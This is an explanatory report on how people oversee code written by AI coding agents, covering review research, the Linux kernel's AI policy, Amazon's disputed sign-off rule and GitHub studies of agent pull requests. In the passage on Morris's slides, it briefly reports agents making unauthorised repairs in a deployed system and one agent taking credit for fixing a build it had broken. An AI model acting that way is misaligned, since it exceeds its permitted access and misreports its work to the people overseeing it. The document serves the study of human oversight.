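# Human oversight of code written by AI agents: where people stand when agents write, review and merge software

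## How agent-written code reaches users, and where a person can stand

A coding agent is an AI model that can read and edit files, run commands and submit code changes, working through many steps on its own. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, writes the code, runs the tests, fixes any failures and returns the finished change. At some companies, agents now do much of the programming, and they write code faster than people can read it.

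Most software teams had long relied on a colleague to read each change before it was added to the product. Now that agents write code, the questions for human oversight are which decisions people keep, which they hand to automatic checks or other agents, and how to tell whether the arrangement works. Some teams still require a person to read every change. Others have people maintain the rules and tests that agents work under, or send a person only the changes that look risky. In a few teams, nobody reads the code at all. Much of the published evidence comes from companies describing their own systems, and some of them sell the tools they describe.

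### From a request to running software

Engineers call the path from an idea to running software the software development lifecycle (SDLC). The steps vary by team, but an example can show the usual sequence. Suppose an online shop wants to let customers cancel an order within an hour of placing it.

The feature starts as a request, and the first decision is whether it is worth having. Next comes the specification, a written account of what the software must do. This raises questions such as whether the hour runs from the order or from the payment, and what happens if the warehouse has already packed the box. A person can answer them in writing or leave the agent to guess. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes an engineering manager who asks the team to write down the design and the reasons for it, and to keep that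 plan with the code so that reviewers have a starting point.

Before the agent starts work, someone has to decide what it may access. They might allow it to use the ordering code and a copy of the database, but not the live payment system. While the agent works, a person can also follow along and approve commands one at a time.

The next stage is continuous integration (CI), which runs tests and other automatic checks on every proposed change. People choose those checks in advance and decide which failures block a change. These choices matter more than they used to, because an agent often writes the tests along with the code. If the agent has misread the specification, the code and the tests may contain the same mistake, and the tests will pass.

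The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed code change that needs checks and approval before it joins the shared code (Meta calls this a diff). Opening one usually triggers the CI checks again. The developer who gave the agent the task normally counts as the author, and can decide whether the change is ready for anyone else to review. Newman and colleagues asked developers what had eased the load on reviewers. Developers most often chose the expectation that authors review their own changes first, which 27% of those who answered put among the two most helpful measures.

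A reviewer then reads the change, comments, asks for revisions and approves or rejects it. Merging adds the approved change to the shared code; Meta calls this "landing". Teams usually have a standing rule about who must approve a change before it is merged. Some require one approval for every change. Under risk-based approval, how many people must approve depends on the change's estimated risk. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes how Meta lets an automated system review and land some low- and medium-risk changes and sends riskier ones to people.

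A team can release merged code gradually. The cancel button might appear for 1% of customers, then 10%, then all. Either a person decides when to widen the release, or the team sets a rule for it in advance. During the release, monitoring tracks error counts, response times and the number of refunds. People decide which numbers set off an alarm and who responds to it. If the change causes a production incident, meaning a failure that affects the running service, the team usually reverts it, which means undoing the merge. Reverting restores the old code quickly but does not recover money that the shop has wrongly refunded. How much a team can safely leave to these later steps therefore depends on the damage a change could do before anyone notices.

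Some teams have moved people from reviewing changes one at a time to setting permissions, CI checks and alarm thresholds, because each of these applies to every change that follows.

### In, on and outside the loop

In March 2026, Kief Morris, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, proposed names for these positions in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026). In the "why loop", people turn an idea into working software, use it and revise the idea. The "how loop" is the work of building the software, including its specifications, code, tests and infrastructure, which are all means to an end. Within the how loop, an outer loop delivers a feature, a middle loop works through its pieces, and an inner loop writes and tests code. For the shop, finding out whether the cancel button reduces calls to customer service belongs to the why loop. Delivering the button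 is the outer how loop, building the refund and the notice to the warehouse belongs to the middle loop, and writing the few lines that compare two times belongs to the inner loop.

Morris expects people to keep the why loop because they want the result. The dispute is over the how loop. A person outside the loop states the aim, judges the working software and leaves agents to build it, which is commonly called "vibe coding". A person in the loop inspects or approves the agent's individual outputs, often line by line. A person on the loop designs and corrects the harness instead of inspecting each output.

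The harness is everything around the model that directs and checks its work: instructions, tools, permissions, tests and review steps. Morris defines it a little more narrowly, as the specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that control the loops. When OpenAI staff built a product without hand-written code, their part of the work was maintaining this layer.

Morris distinguishes "in the loop" from "on the loop" by what people do when they dislike what the agent has produced. Suppose the cancel function lets any logged-in customer cancel anyone's order. An engineer who adds the missing check, or tells the agent to add it, is in the loop. An engineer is on the loop when they add a rule to the agent's instructions and a CI test that fails whenever code changes an order without confirming whose it is. These labels describe actions, so the same engineer may well do both, which would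 be sensible when the security hole is live.

Morris's case for moving onto the loop is mostly about speed. Agents generate code faster than people can inspect it, so a person who insists on inspecting all of it delays the work, and agents do better work when they can check it themselves. Morris also argues against staying outside the loop altogether, because tidy code still matters when no human edits it. Agents change well-structured code faster and get stuck less. Morris bases both arguments on professional experience and gives no measurements. Morris concedes that a developer who stays in the loop can sometimes fix in seconds a fault that an agent repeatedly fails to fix.

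A person on the loop still needs a way to learn about faults. Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* applies Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of control theory which says that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as the system it controls has in its states. No reviewer can match the variety in a stream of agent changes. Engineers therefore reduce the information that reaches them, for instance with a dashboard that alerts only when a success rate drops below 98%, and amplify their own instructions, for instance with a file of design rules that every agent reads.

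Such a filter hides whatever nobody thought to measure. Thoughtworks therefore recommends regular spot checks under the name "Go See", a practice from lean management. Once a week, for example, an engineer might pick three complex pull requests at random and read them closely. In a hypothetical example, the engineer finds an inefficient data structure that passed every test but would cause trouble as the service grew. Under this recommendation, even people on the loop still read some code, and they have to stay good enough at it to notice what the tests missed.

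Morris's talk slides, *Taking Agentic Engineering End to End*, extend the harness past the merge into the running service. Its "guides" are instructions on how to build, and its "sensors" detect what is not good. Some sensors, such as mutation testing, give readings before release. In mutation testing, a tool deliberately breaks the code to check whether the tests catch it. Other sensors, such as user satisfaction and sales figures, give readings only after release. Agents did badly at this late stage of the lifecycle. Some made repairs in the deployed system, and Morris's remedy is to cut off their access to it. In a separate exchange, an agent took credit for fixing a build that it had broken itself.

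In the last stage of Morris's model, the "agentic flywheel", agents propose improvements to the harness. They receive test results, data from the live service, logs of what users did and commercial results, and after each step of the workflow they recommend changes to anything upstream that could have improved the result. At first a person considers each recommendation. Later the agents add them to the team's list of pending work, with scores for risk, cost and benefit, and the team may let those with certain scores go through automatically. Morris concedes that for routine work this might end up looking a lot like people outside the loop. A change to the harness also alters the checks on all later changes, so a bad recommendation that gets through can do more harm than a bad line of code.

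### The two jobs of code review

Whether people can safely stop reading code changes depends on what the reading was for. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as a forgotten corner case. Another 29% proposed improvements to things like readability, and the next largest group was questions and answers about what a change did and why.

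Review also served to spread understanding of the code. All but one of the people interviewed brought up learning as a reason for review, although the researchers did not ask about it. Managers wrote about educating junior staff and preparing "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts knew. Only 8% of the programmers ranked knowledge transfer first. Only 12 of the 570 comments were specifically about it, but comment counts are a poor measure of learning because a reviewer can learn a lot from a change without writing anything.

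These two jobs depend on each other. In the same survey, 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which the programmers mostly described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. If a team leaves fault-finding to machines for a few years, fewer of its people may be able to do it when a hard case comes up.

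Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, thinks that agents can take over both checking changes and helping people understand the code. An agent can hold the whole file, the tests and the history of each function in view at once, and it does not tire. People facing long, plausible, machine-written changes tend to approve them because the tests pass. Agents can also write explanations and update the documentation with every merge, which Monperrus considers more reliable than a busy colleague's passing remarks. Human approval would remain for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility.

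Monperrus argues from existing studies and presents no new data, and the argument is much stronger on defects than on understanding. Bacchelli and Bird's counts support the claim that human reviewers rarely comment on deep faults. But an explanation spreads knowledge only if someone reads it, and a required review at least gave people a reason to read. Monperrus concedes one loss, the informal conversation through which teams pass on unwritten knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

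Bird returned to the subject in 2026 with *Level Up!*, written when agents were in wide use. Newman, Bird and two colleagues, three of the four from Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Of the 322 who answered questions on how review had changed, 71% said their own reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Review now felt less like a chance to mentor to 62%, while 19% disagreed. Opinion was split 43% to 38% on whether review had become less useful for keeping up an understanding of the codebase, which is too close to show a change.

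One interviewee said mentoring is lost because comments meant for a junior engineer now go straight into that engineer's agent, and the reviewer becomes "just a pass through back to these LLMs". Reviewers used to do a good deal of teaching through such comments. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier research that found educational guidance in 27.41% of open-source pull requests.

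### The pressure on review

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that …* (Kerner, 2026), written for VentureBeat, reports on a survey about AI and code review by LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for engineering leaders. In November 2026 the survey had results from 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom had completed it. Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown larger. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

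Some 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Many of these organisations also use human review, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. It is less clear how thorough the manual review is, since 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 22% said their organisation tracks the defects that reach production, so few organisations could say whether any of this review works.

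CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey and stands to gain if readers conclude that people cannot keep up. But the larger study by Newman and colleagues supports the basic complaint. In that study, 56% of respondents said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted authoring began, while 22% said it had become easier. The study gives less support to products like CodeRabbit's. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviewing better and faster, but those who used it for reviews reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it.

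Figures on output also suggest that people have become the limiting factor. According to Quartz's (2026) summary, a May 2026 working paper covering more than 100,000 developers found that the latest AI coding tools raised lines of code by 741% and software releases by 20%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so at 0.25 much more AI effort adds little unless human effort grows too. The gap between 741% and 20% overstates the problem somewhat, because more lines of code do not make proportionally more software, and review is only one of the human steps before a release.

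LeadDev also asked respondents who is accountable for how code behaves in production when one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent named the person who requested the change, who may never have seen the code, and 14 percent named the person who approved it.

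## The Linux kernel and Amazon: a person answers for each change

The Linux kernel project's written policy makes the person who submits a change responsible for it, whatever tool wrote it. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most web servers and every Android phone. Contributors send changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. The maintainer of the affected part of the kernel accepts or rejects each patch, and accepted patches go up to Linus Torvalds, who started the project and makes its main releases.

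### The kernel's rule

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that every patch needs. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence, and only a human can legally certify that. The human who signs must also review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for the contribution. These rules first shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

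A companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers disclosure. It applies when a tool created a meaningful part of a contribution, so it doesn't cover spelling corrections, autocompletion or mechanical renaming. Contributors should name the tools, identify the parts the tools affected and explain how they tested the result. If one prompt or a few short ones produced most of the code, they should include the prompts, but for longer sessions a summary is enough.

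Contributors must also understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, a maintainer may reject the work without a detailed review. Each maintainer otherwise decides how to treat generated patches, and may handle them like any others, refuse them outright, ask for extra testing or give them lower priority than human-written work. A maintainer who dislikes the code can suggest a better prompt instead of specific edits. The more of a patch a tool generated, the more scrutiny its submitter should expect. The guidelines don't include a test of how closely the submitter has read the code, so maintainers have to judge that from the patch and the submitter's answers to questions about it.

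For bug fixes, the rule also sets out steps for the AI assistant. Unless the bug is trivial, the assistant must try to create a reproducer, a program or procedure that triggers the bug, and must stop if the bug is not real. It must then write a fix, build it and check that it works. If it could not build or test something, it must say so in the report. It must never send anything itself, so a person decides whether to submit. The rule includes these steps because maintainers have been losing time to unverified reports, many of them invalid, and to untested fixes.

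Disclosure has worked less well. For several months, contributors were supposed to put an "Assisted-by" tag in the permanent record of each AI-assisted patch. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in a near-final version of Linux 7.3 had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. In July, the kernel developer Jeff Layton had already proposed dropping the requirement, partly because it was unclear what the information was for. Laurent Pinchart pointed out in his reply to Layton (2026) that the general guidelines would still call for disclosure.

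The rule no longer includes the tag. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but the agreed place to say so is now the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). LPAR, a critical blog, objects that it will be hard to tell whether a language model introduced a serious defect. That is a real loss, but the tag was a poor way to trace such defects, because the contributors who used it were probably the more careful ones and plenty of AI-assisted work went untagged.

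Torvalds opposes restrictions on particular tools and argues that what matters is whether developers understand their code. AI models now review patches too. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, describes a review bot called Sashiko and reports that the developer Jakub Kicinski announced in August that there was funding to use Meta's models. Several models examine each patch, in the hope of filtering out faults that one of them has made up.

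All this still takes up maintainers' time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer gave up part of the job because of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made patches. A rule that requires submitters to check their own work saves maintainers time only when submitters follow it, and someone has to read a patch at least briefly to tell whether they did.

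### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, news reports suggested that Amazon had adopted a stricter version of the same idea, in which a second person answers for the change, but Amazon denies this.

Early that month, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, then asked staff to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell's briefing note said that junior and mid-level engineers would need engineers senior to them to sign off any AI-assisted change.

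*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year, and the second left this out. The article also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell had described safeguards for generative AI as not yet fully established and had promised "controlled friction" for releases that affect the most critical parts of the shop.

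Amazon replied in a public statement that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the damage to its own systems, which let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. It said reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false. Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’*.

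NDTV, summarising a Business Insider story based on internal documents, describes a broader rule, a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 Amazon systems whose failure directly affects shoppers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. By NDTV's account, this requirement depended on the system being changed, not on whether AI had helped write the change.

The only evidence for the sign-off rule is therefore one reported sentence in an internal note, and the rule has been flatly denied. Nobody has published figures on whether extra reviews made the site more reliable. Going by Amazon's account of the incident, a senior colleague might have known that the wiki was out of date, if the engineer's action went through review at all. Limiting how much of the site one action could affect would have reduced the damage even if nobody had known.

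### What a human reader adds

The argument from accountability is the simplest. *Bring Receipts* (Grebenyuk, 2026) reproduces a 1979 IBM training slide that begins "A computer can never be held accountable". A contributor whose name stays on a patch has a reason to check it before sending it. If the patch causes trouble, maintainers know whom to ask and can check that person's next patch more closely. An agent has no such reputation to protect, and it cannot give the legal assurance that kernel developers need about the origin of code. But accountability only gives people a reason to check. They can still sign off on a patch without reading it, so even a complete record of approvals may not show that anyone made a considered decision.

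The second argument is that people keep understanding the system by reading changes to it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes this as a lucky by-product of speed. Senior engineers could read code faster than juniors could write it, so reviewers kept up, and the team learned how the system fitted together by reading each other's changes. When agents write the code, this learning no longer happens automatically. How much a team loses depends on how long the code will be used and how many people need to understand it. Someone working alone on a new project with no users has no teammates who need to understand the code.

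The kernel depends on this learning more than most companies do, because it recruits its future maintainers from its contributors. During the debate about the tag, the kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes agreed with a colleague that simple clean-up patches matter even though a language model could write them. Such patches give newcomers something to be excited about and a reason to stay. If agents do all the easy work, the project may have cleaner code but, ten years later, fewer people who can judge the hard patches.

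A reader who knows the product can also question whether a change should exist at all, while tests and most automated reviewers compare the change with its stated purpose. In the earlier online shop example, an agent might add a setting that lets each warehouse choose its own cancellation period. Even if the code is correct and well tested, a reviewer might refuse it because customers wouldn't understand why the period varies.

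This argument is strongest in open source, where strangers send patches that nobody asked for and review is often a maintainer's first chance to refuse the idea. A company can usually decide whether it wants a change before an agent writes any code, which takes less work. It then needs to check again at review mainly because agents sometimes add things on their own.

### What human reviewers find

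The case for human review is weaker for finding faults. In Bacchelli and Bird's Microsoft study, only 14% of review comments concerned defects. An older study, *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009), classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. It defined "defect" more broadly, and 75% of those found made the code harder to understand or change without affecting how the software visibly behaved. Such defects are worth fixing, especially if agents work better in tidy code, as Morris argues, but they are not what most managers have in mind when they require human approval for safety.

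Counts of review comments don't show how many faults reviewers missed, so to measure that, researchers have to plant a fault and see who notices. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues asked 146 participants, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review code that was insecure because it accepted outside data without properly checking it. Many who missed the weakness at first found it after being warned it was there, but 60 of the 146 still could not. Participants were reading unfamiliar code in an online experiment with nothing at stake, so a maintainer reading code they know well would probably do better. The study also predates coding agents. But the code was short, and reviewers of real changes rarely get a warning.

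Reviewers appear to get worse at finding defects as changes grow. The usual source for this is a 2006 study at Cisco, published by Jason Cohen and colleagues in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. It covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. Reviewers reported fewer defects per thousand lines in larger changes, and the book recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. Cohen's company sold the review software that Cisco used. The lower rate may also partly reflect more routine code in large changes, with fewer defects per line. Even so, the larger pull requests that most respondents to the LeadDev survey reported make the advice harder to follow.

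When there is too much code to review, teams can also stop following the rule without anyone deciding to drop it. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, median review time rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. Osmani argues that reviewers could not keep up, so teams began merging code unread. The figures fit this explanation, though the teams may have changed in other ways over the same period.

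AI-assisted code may also contain more problems for reviewers to find. CodeRabbit, the vendor behind the LeadDev survey, compared 320 open-source pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people alone. According to Osmani, it found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-assisted group, including about 75% more problems of logic and correctness. CodeRabbit published this in December 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the ratio may no longer hold. It also did not assign the same tasks to both groups, and people may give AI different work from their own.

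The Linux kernel now has a machine comment on patches that people also read. The closest experiment to this arrangement is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers recorded more than 50 hours of work by 29 experienced reviewers. The reviewers examined programs, some with an automatically generated review to start from and some without. Those who started from the machine's comments found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. They tended to focus on the code the machine had commented on and search less elsewhere. The experiment used older models and tested AI-written reviews, so it doesn't show how well people judge AI-written code. It does suggest that a person who starts from a machine's review adds less independent checking than people would expect from a second reviewer.

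Supporters of automatic review can cite Sashiko's published results, which Cafe Bedouin describes in *The Tag They Had to Invent*. Sashiko reportedly found 53.6% of a set of kernel bugs that had passed human review and needed fixing later. This is good evidence that Sashiko catches faults that people miss. It can't show that Sashiko is the better reviewer overall, because human reviewers had missed every bug in the set. A fair comparison would also include bugs that people caught before merging, and would count false alarms on both sides.

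### Proof supplied with the change

If people are poor at finding faults by reading code, they could check something easier to judge. Alex Grebenyuk, an iPhone app developer who has agents write most of the code, asks the agents for evidence that a person can verify in about a minute without building the app.

Grebenyuk starts an agent on a batch of reported bugs. The agent works on each bug in a separate copy of the code with its own simulated phone. It must first reproduce the bug in the unfixed code, and it stops if it can't. Otherwise it makes the change, reviews its own work, fixes the faults it confirms and tests again. A second agent then checks how the change fits the rest of the code, for instance whether it duplicates an existing function or could break dependent code. The first agent opens a pull request only after this check. The pull request includes screenshots from before and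 after the fix, a video if a still image isn't enough, and, if the logic can be tested, tests that fail without the fix.

In one case, the podcast app Pocket Casts showed the elapsed and remaining time on the wrong sides of the progress bar in languages written from right to left. Two screenshots show the fault and the fix, so someone who can't program could confirm that the times have swapped places. Reading the layout code would take longer and might leave the reviewer less sure.

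Grebenyuk requires proof that each change works and a human who owns the decision to merge it, but does not require a human to read all the code. The agent rates each change's risk. For low-risk changes, Grebenyuk reads only the description and the evidence. Grebenyuk reads the code of medium-risk changes, and a teammate also reads the code of high-risk ones, such as changes to purchases or sign-in. A script can raise the agent's rating but never lower it, and it rates every change to the critical areas as high-risk.

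Since Grebenyuk moved the agent's review ahead of the pull request, the project's separate AI reviewer has flagged 1 of 11 pull requests (9%), for a trivial matter. Before that, it had flagged 10 of 23 (43%) on the same kind of fixes. With so few cases, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The flag rate is also a weak measure, because an agent that has already run an automated review and fixed what it found will naturally leave less for the next automated reviewer to flag. Grebenyuk doesn't report how many bugs reached users before or after the change.

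In a distant parallel, reviewers in the Cisco study found far fewer defects in changes whose authors had added explanatory notes before the review. Cohen and colleagues suspected that writing the notes made authors check their own work. Careful authors may also have been more likely to write notes, or confident explanations may have made reviewers less critical. The last possibility matters more when an agent writes the explanation, because it can produce a persuasive one for any change. A screenshot or a failing test is less likely than an explanation to mislead a reviewer, provided that the agent really ran the software.

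This kind of evidence covers only what someone thought to check. A video of the shop's new cancel button would look fine even if the code had the security hole described earlier. Grebenyuk's script exists partly because screenshots don't show what else a change touched. The kernel's rule addresses the same problem by requiring the assistant to supply a reproducer and a tested fix, while still requiring the submitter to read all the code.

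Proof also does little to keep a team familiar with its own software. Grebenyuk suggests a weekly brief, written by an agent, that covers only important changes, such as a new pattern in the code, and includes a video of what is different in the app. That would take far less time than reviewing every pull request. But Grebenyuk also thinks people still need to know the architecture and its critical parts to make sense of what the agents show them, and it is doubtful that anyone could learn those from a summary.

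## Agents' pull requests on GitHub: how much human review takes place

Even where a rule requires people to check each change, they may not always do it. In 2026 several groups of researchers studied how people handle agents' work using public records from GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. These records show who opened each pull request, who commented on it and which account merged it.

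Most of these studies used the same dataset, AIDev. The part they analysed contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories (a repository holds one project's code), each with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks (Russo 2026, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*). OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor produced these pull requests between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025. Those versions were much weaker than the agents developers use now. Because the studies share their data, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

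### Who starts a change and who merges it

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, separated starting a change from authorising it. For each of the 29,585 pull requests in AIDev that had been merged or closed, they recorded which account saved the first edits and which account merged it. About 92% of these pull requests came from the second and third quarters of 2025. Codex accounted for 70% of the sample and Claude Code for only 338 pull requests.

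Agents' accounts opened at least 96% of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people's accounts opened at least 95.6% of those made with Codex and Claude Code. People's accounts did nearly all the merging for every agent. Bot accounts made 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total.

The contrast between the agents comes partly from which account opens the pull request. According to Russo, Codex and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them, while Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts. A change that Codex wrote entirely can therefore count as started by a person.

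Of the 54 bot merges, 33 followed a human review, so the bot probably carried out a person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, but an agent may not have decided those either, because a project can set GitHub to merge any change that passes its tests. Chung and Hassan treat the 21 as an upper limit on merges that agents decided alone. That holds only if no agent merged anything through a developer's account, and these records don't show whether any did.

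The agents also differed in how often their work went to review. Someone requested or gave a review on about 90% of Copilot's pull requests and about half of Devin's and Cursor's. About three quarters of Codex's went straight to a merge. But in 34 repositories that used both kinds of agent, part of this contrast reversed, which suggests that the projects' rules matter as well as the tool. The sample lacks many of the longest discussions. It leaves out 2,107 of Copilot's 4,971 pull requests, mostly because the data collection stopped after 30 events and missed how they ended.

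### Changes with no recorded review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, checked who reviewed each of the 33,596 pull requests. They found no recorded review for 61% and reviews by agents alone for 23%. A person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

Someone may still have read some of the other 84%. A maintainer who reads every line and merges the change without commenting leaves no trace of the review, and neither does a developer who checks the agent's work in an editor before opening the pull request. Duma and colleagues could not distinguish silent approval from no review, so they counted both as unreviewed. Their sample also includes pull requests that nobody merged, where a missing review did no harm.

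The records can also make review look more thorough than it was. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough reading appear as the same event. The 16% therefore measures how often people left a record of reviewing, and some of them may have barely looked at the code.

Much of the 61% also seems to come from the kind of project where agents opened the most pull requests. In repositories where the data included pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in 30.1% of the 9,616 agent pull requests and 30.8% of the 5,574 human ones. Subtracting these repositories from the total leaves about 24,000 agent pull requests, and a person took part in only about 10% of those. Many may come from projects where one developer runs an agent and has no colleague to ask for a review.

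In the shared repositories, the clearest difference was that about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests gave an agent an instruction, such as to fix a formatting error or rerun the tests, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Across all the agent pull requests, the share was 28%. Duma and colleagues classified the comments using rules that matched an agent's name next to a verb such as "fix" or "run". The results agreed with hand labels for 96.5% of 800 comments.

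However, a single review comment can both steer an agent and reflect a judgement of its code. In the online shop example, a reviewer might tell Copilot to add the missing check that customers are cancelling their own orders. That reviewer has read the code and found a serious fault, but the rules would count the comment as steering. A reviewer who writes "thanks" and merges would fall into the remaining category, which includes both small talk and detailed criticism. The figures show that people now use review comments to direct agents, as one developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues complained, but they do not measure how much judgement went into those directions.

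### Merges within two minutes

How quickly a pull request is merged may also indicate how much review it received. In about 280 repositories, Russo found that 9.6% of agents' pull requests and 2.9% of people's were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. Of all the merged agent pull requests in the dataset, 57.7% were merged in less than six minutes. Merged agent pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

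Two minutes is enough time to read a small fix but not much else, though a developer may have read the code before opening the pull request. Owners or members of the project started 43.8% of the agents' pull requests but wrote only 27.8% of the human ones. These developers can check the agent's work privately, then open the pull request as a formality and merge it at once, which leaves the same record as merging it without any check.

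Russo mainly wanted to know how much waiting time depends on the project. Suppose one repository settles three pull requests in 1, 2 and 4 hours and another takes 20, 40 and 80. The waits vary within each repository, but most of the variation is between the two. Russo fitted a statistical model to the logarithm of waiting time, adjusting for factors such as the size of the change and the popularity of the project. The model splits the remaining variance into a part between repositories, τ², and a part within them, σ², so the between-repository share is τ² / (τ² + σ²).

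For 10,623 agent pull requests in 280 repositories, the variance between repositories (τ²) was 1.09 and the variance within them (σ²) was 2.53, so 30% of the total variance lay between repositories. For 36,102 human pull requests in the same repositories, the values were 0.62 and 3.00, so the share was 17%. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for humans (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, the typical wait is about 2.8 times as long as in an average repository for an agent's change, and about 2.2 times as long for a person's.

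An average across GitHub therefore combines projects that accept agents' work with little review and projects that make it wait. It is unclear why projects differ. The size of agents' pull requests also varied more between repositories than the size of people's, so some of the difference may arise before any review. Written rules could explain little of it, because only 7 of 316 repositories had a policy on agents' contributions in force when an agent submitted work. A team that wants to know whether its own oversight is slipping would learn more from comparing its agents' pull requests with its human ones than from comparing itself with GitHub as a whole.

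### Changes since mid-2025

More recent data suggest that merging agents' pull requests without human review has become much rarer. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026 and identified the work of ten coding agents, including the five in AIDev. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026. The share for people's pull requests held steady at about 14%.

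Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of the opposite trend. They followed 400 people in the AIDev dataset who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, and who made 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

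Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to approving agents' work, but their study had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents had improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be the right response. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts somewhat against improvement in the agents as the explanation. But for any one reviewer, experience and the date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

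The two results are compatible. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues looked at what reviewers did during a review. Reviewers may be looking at more of the agents' changes but giving each one less attention. The study periods also overlap by only about three months.

How often someone other than the author reviews an agent's pull request depends on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as the author or as a reviewer. In the average project studied by Agarwal and colleagues, that developer was the only person who reviewed 40.1% of merged agent pull requests. The author was the only person in the discussion on 21.5% of human pull requests. If the developer counts as the author, someone else reviewed 25.4% of agents' pull requests, about half the 48.0% for people's. If the agent counts as the author and the developer as a reviewer,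 the figure for agents is 65.5%, about a third higher than for people.

The better count depends on what the review is for. The developer who launched the agent can catch its coding mistakes but is less likely to notice a mistake in their own instructions. If they are the only reviewer, nobody else on the team learns about the change.

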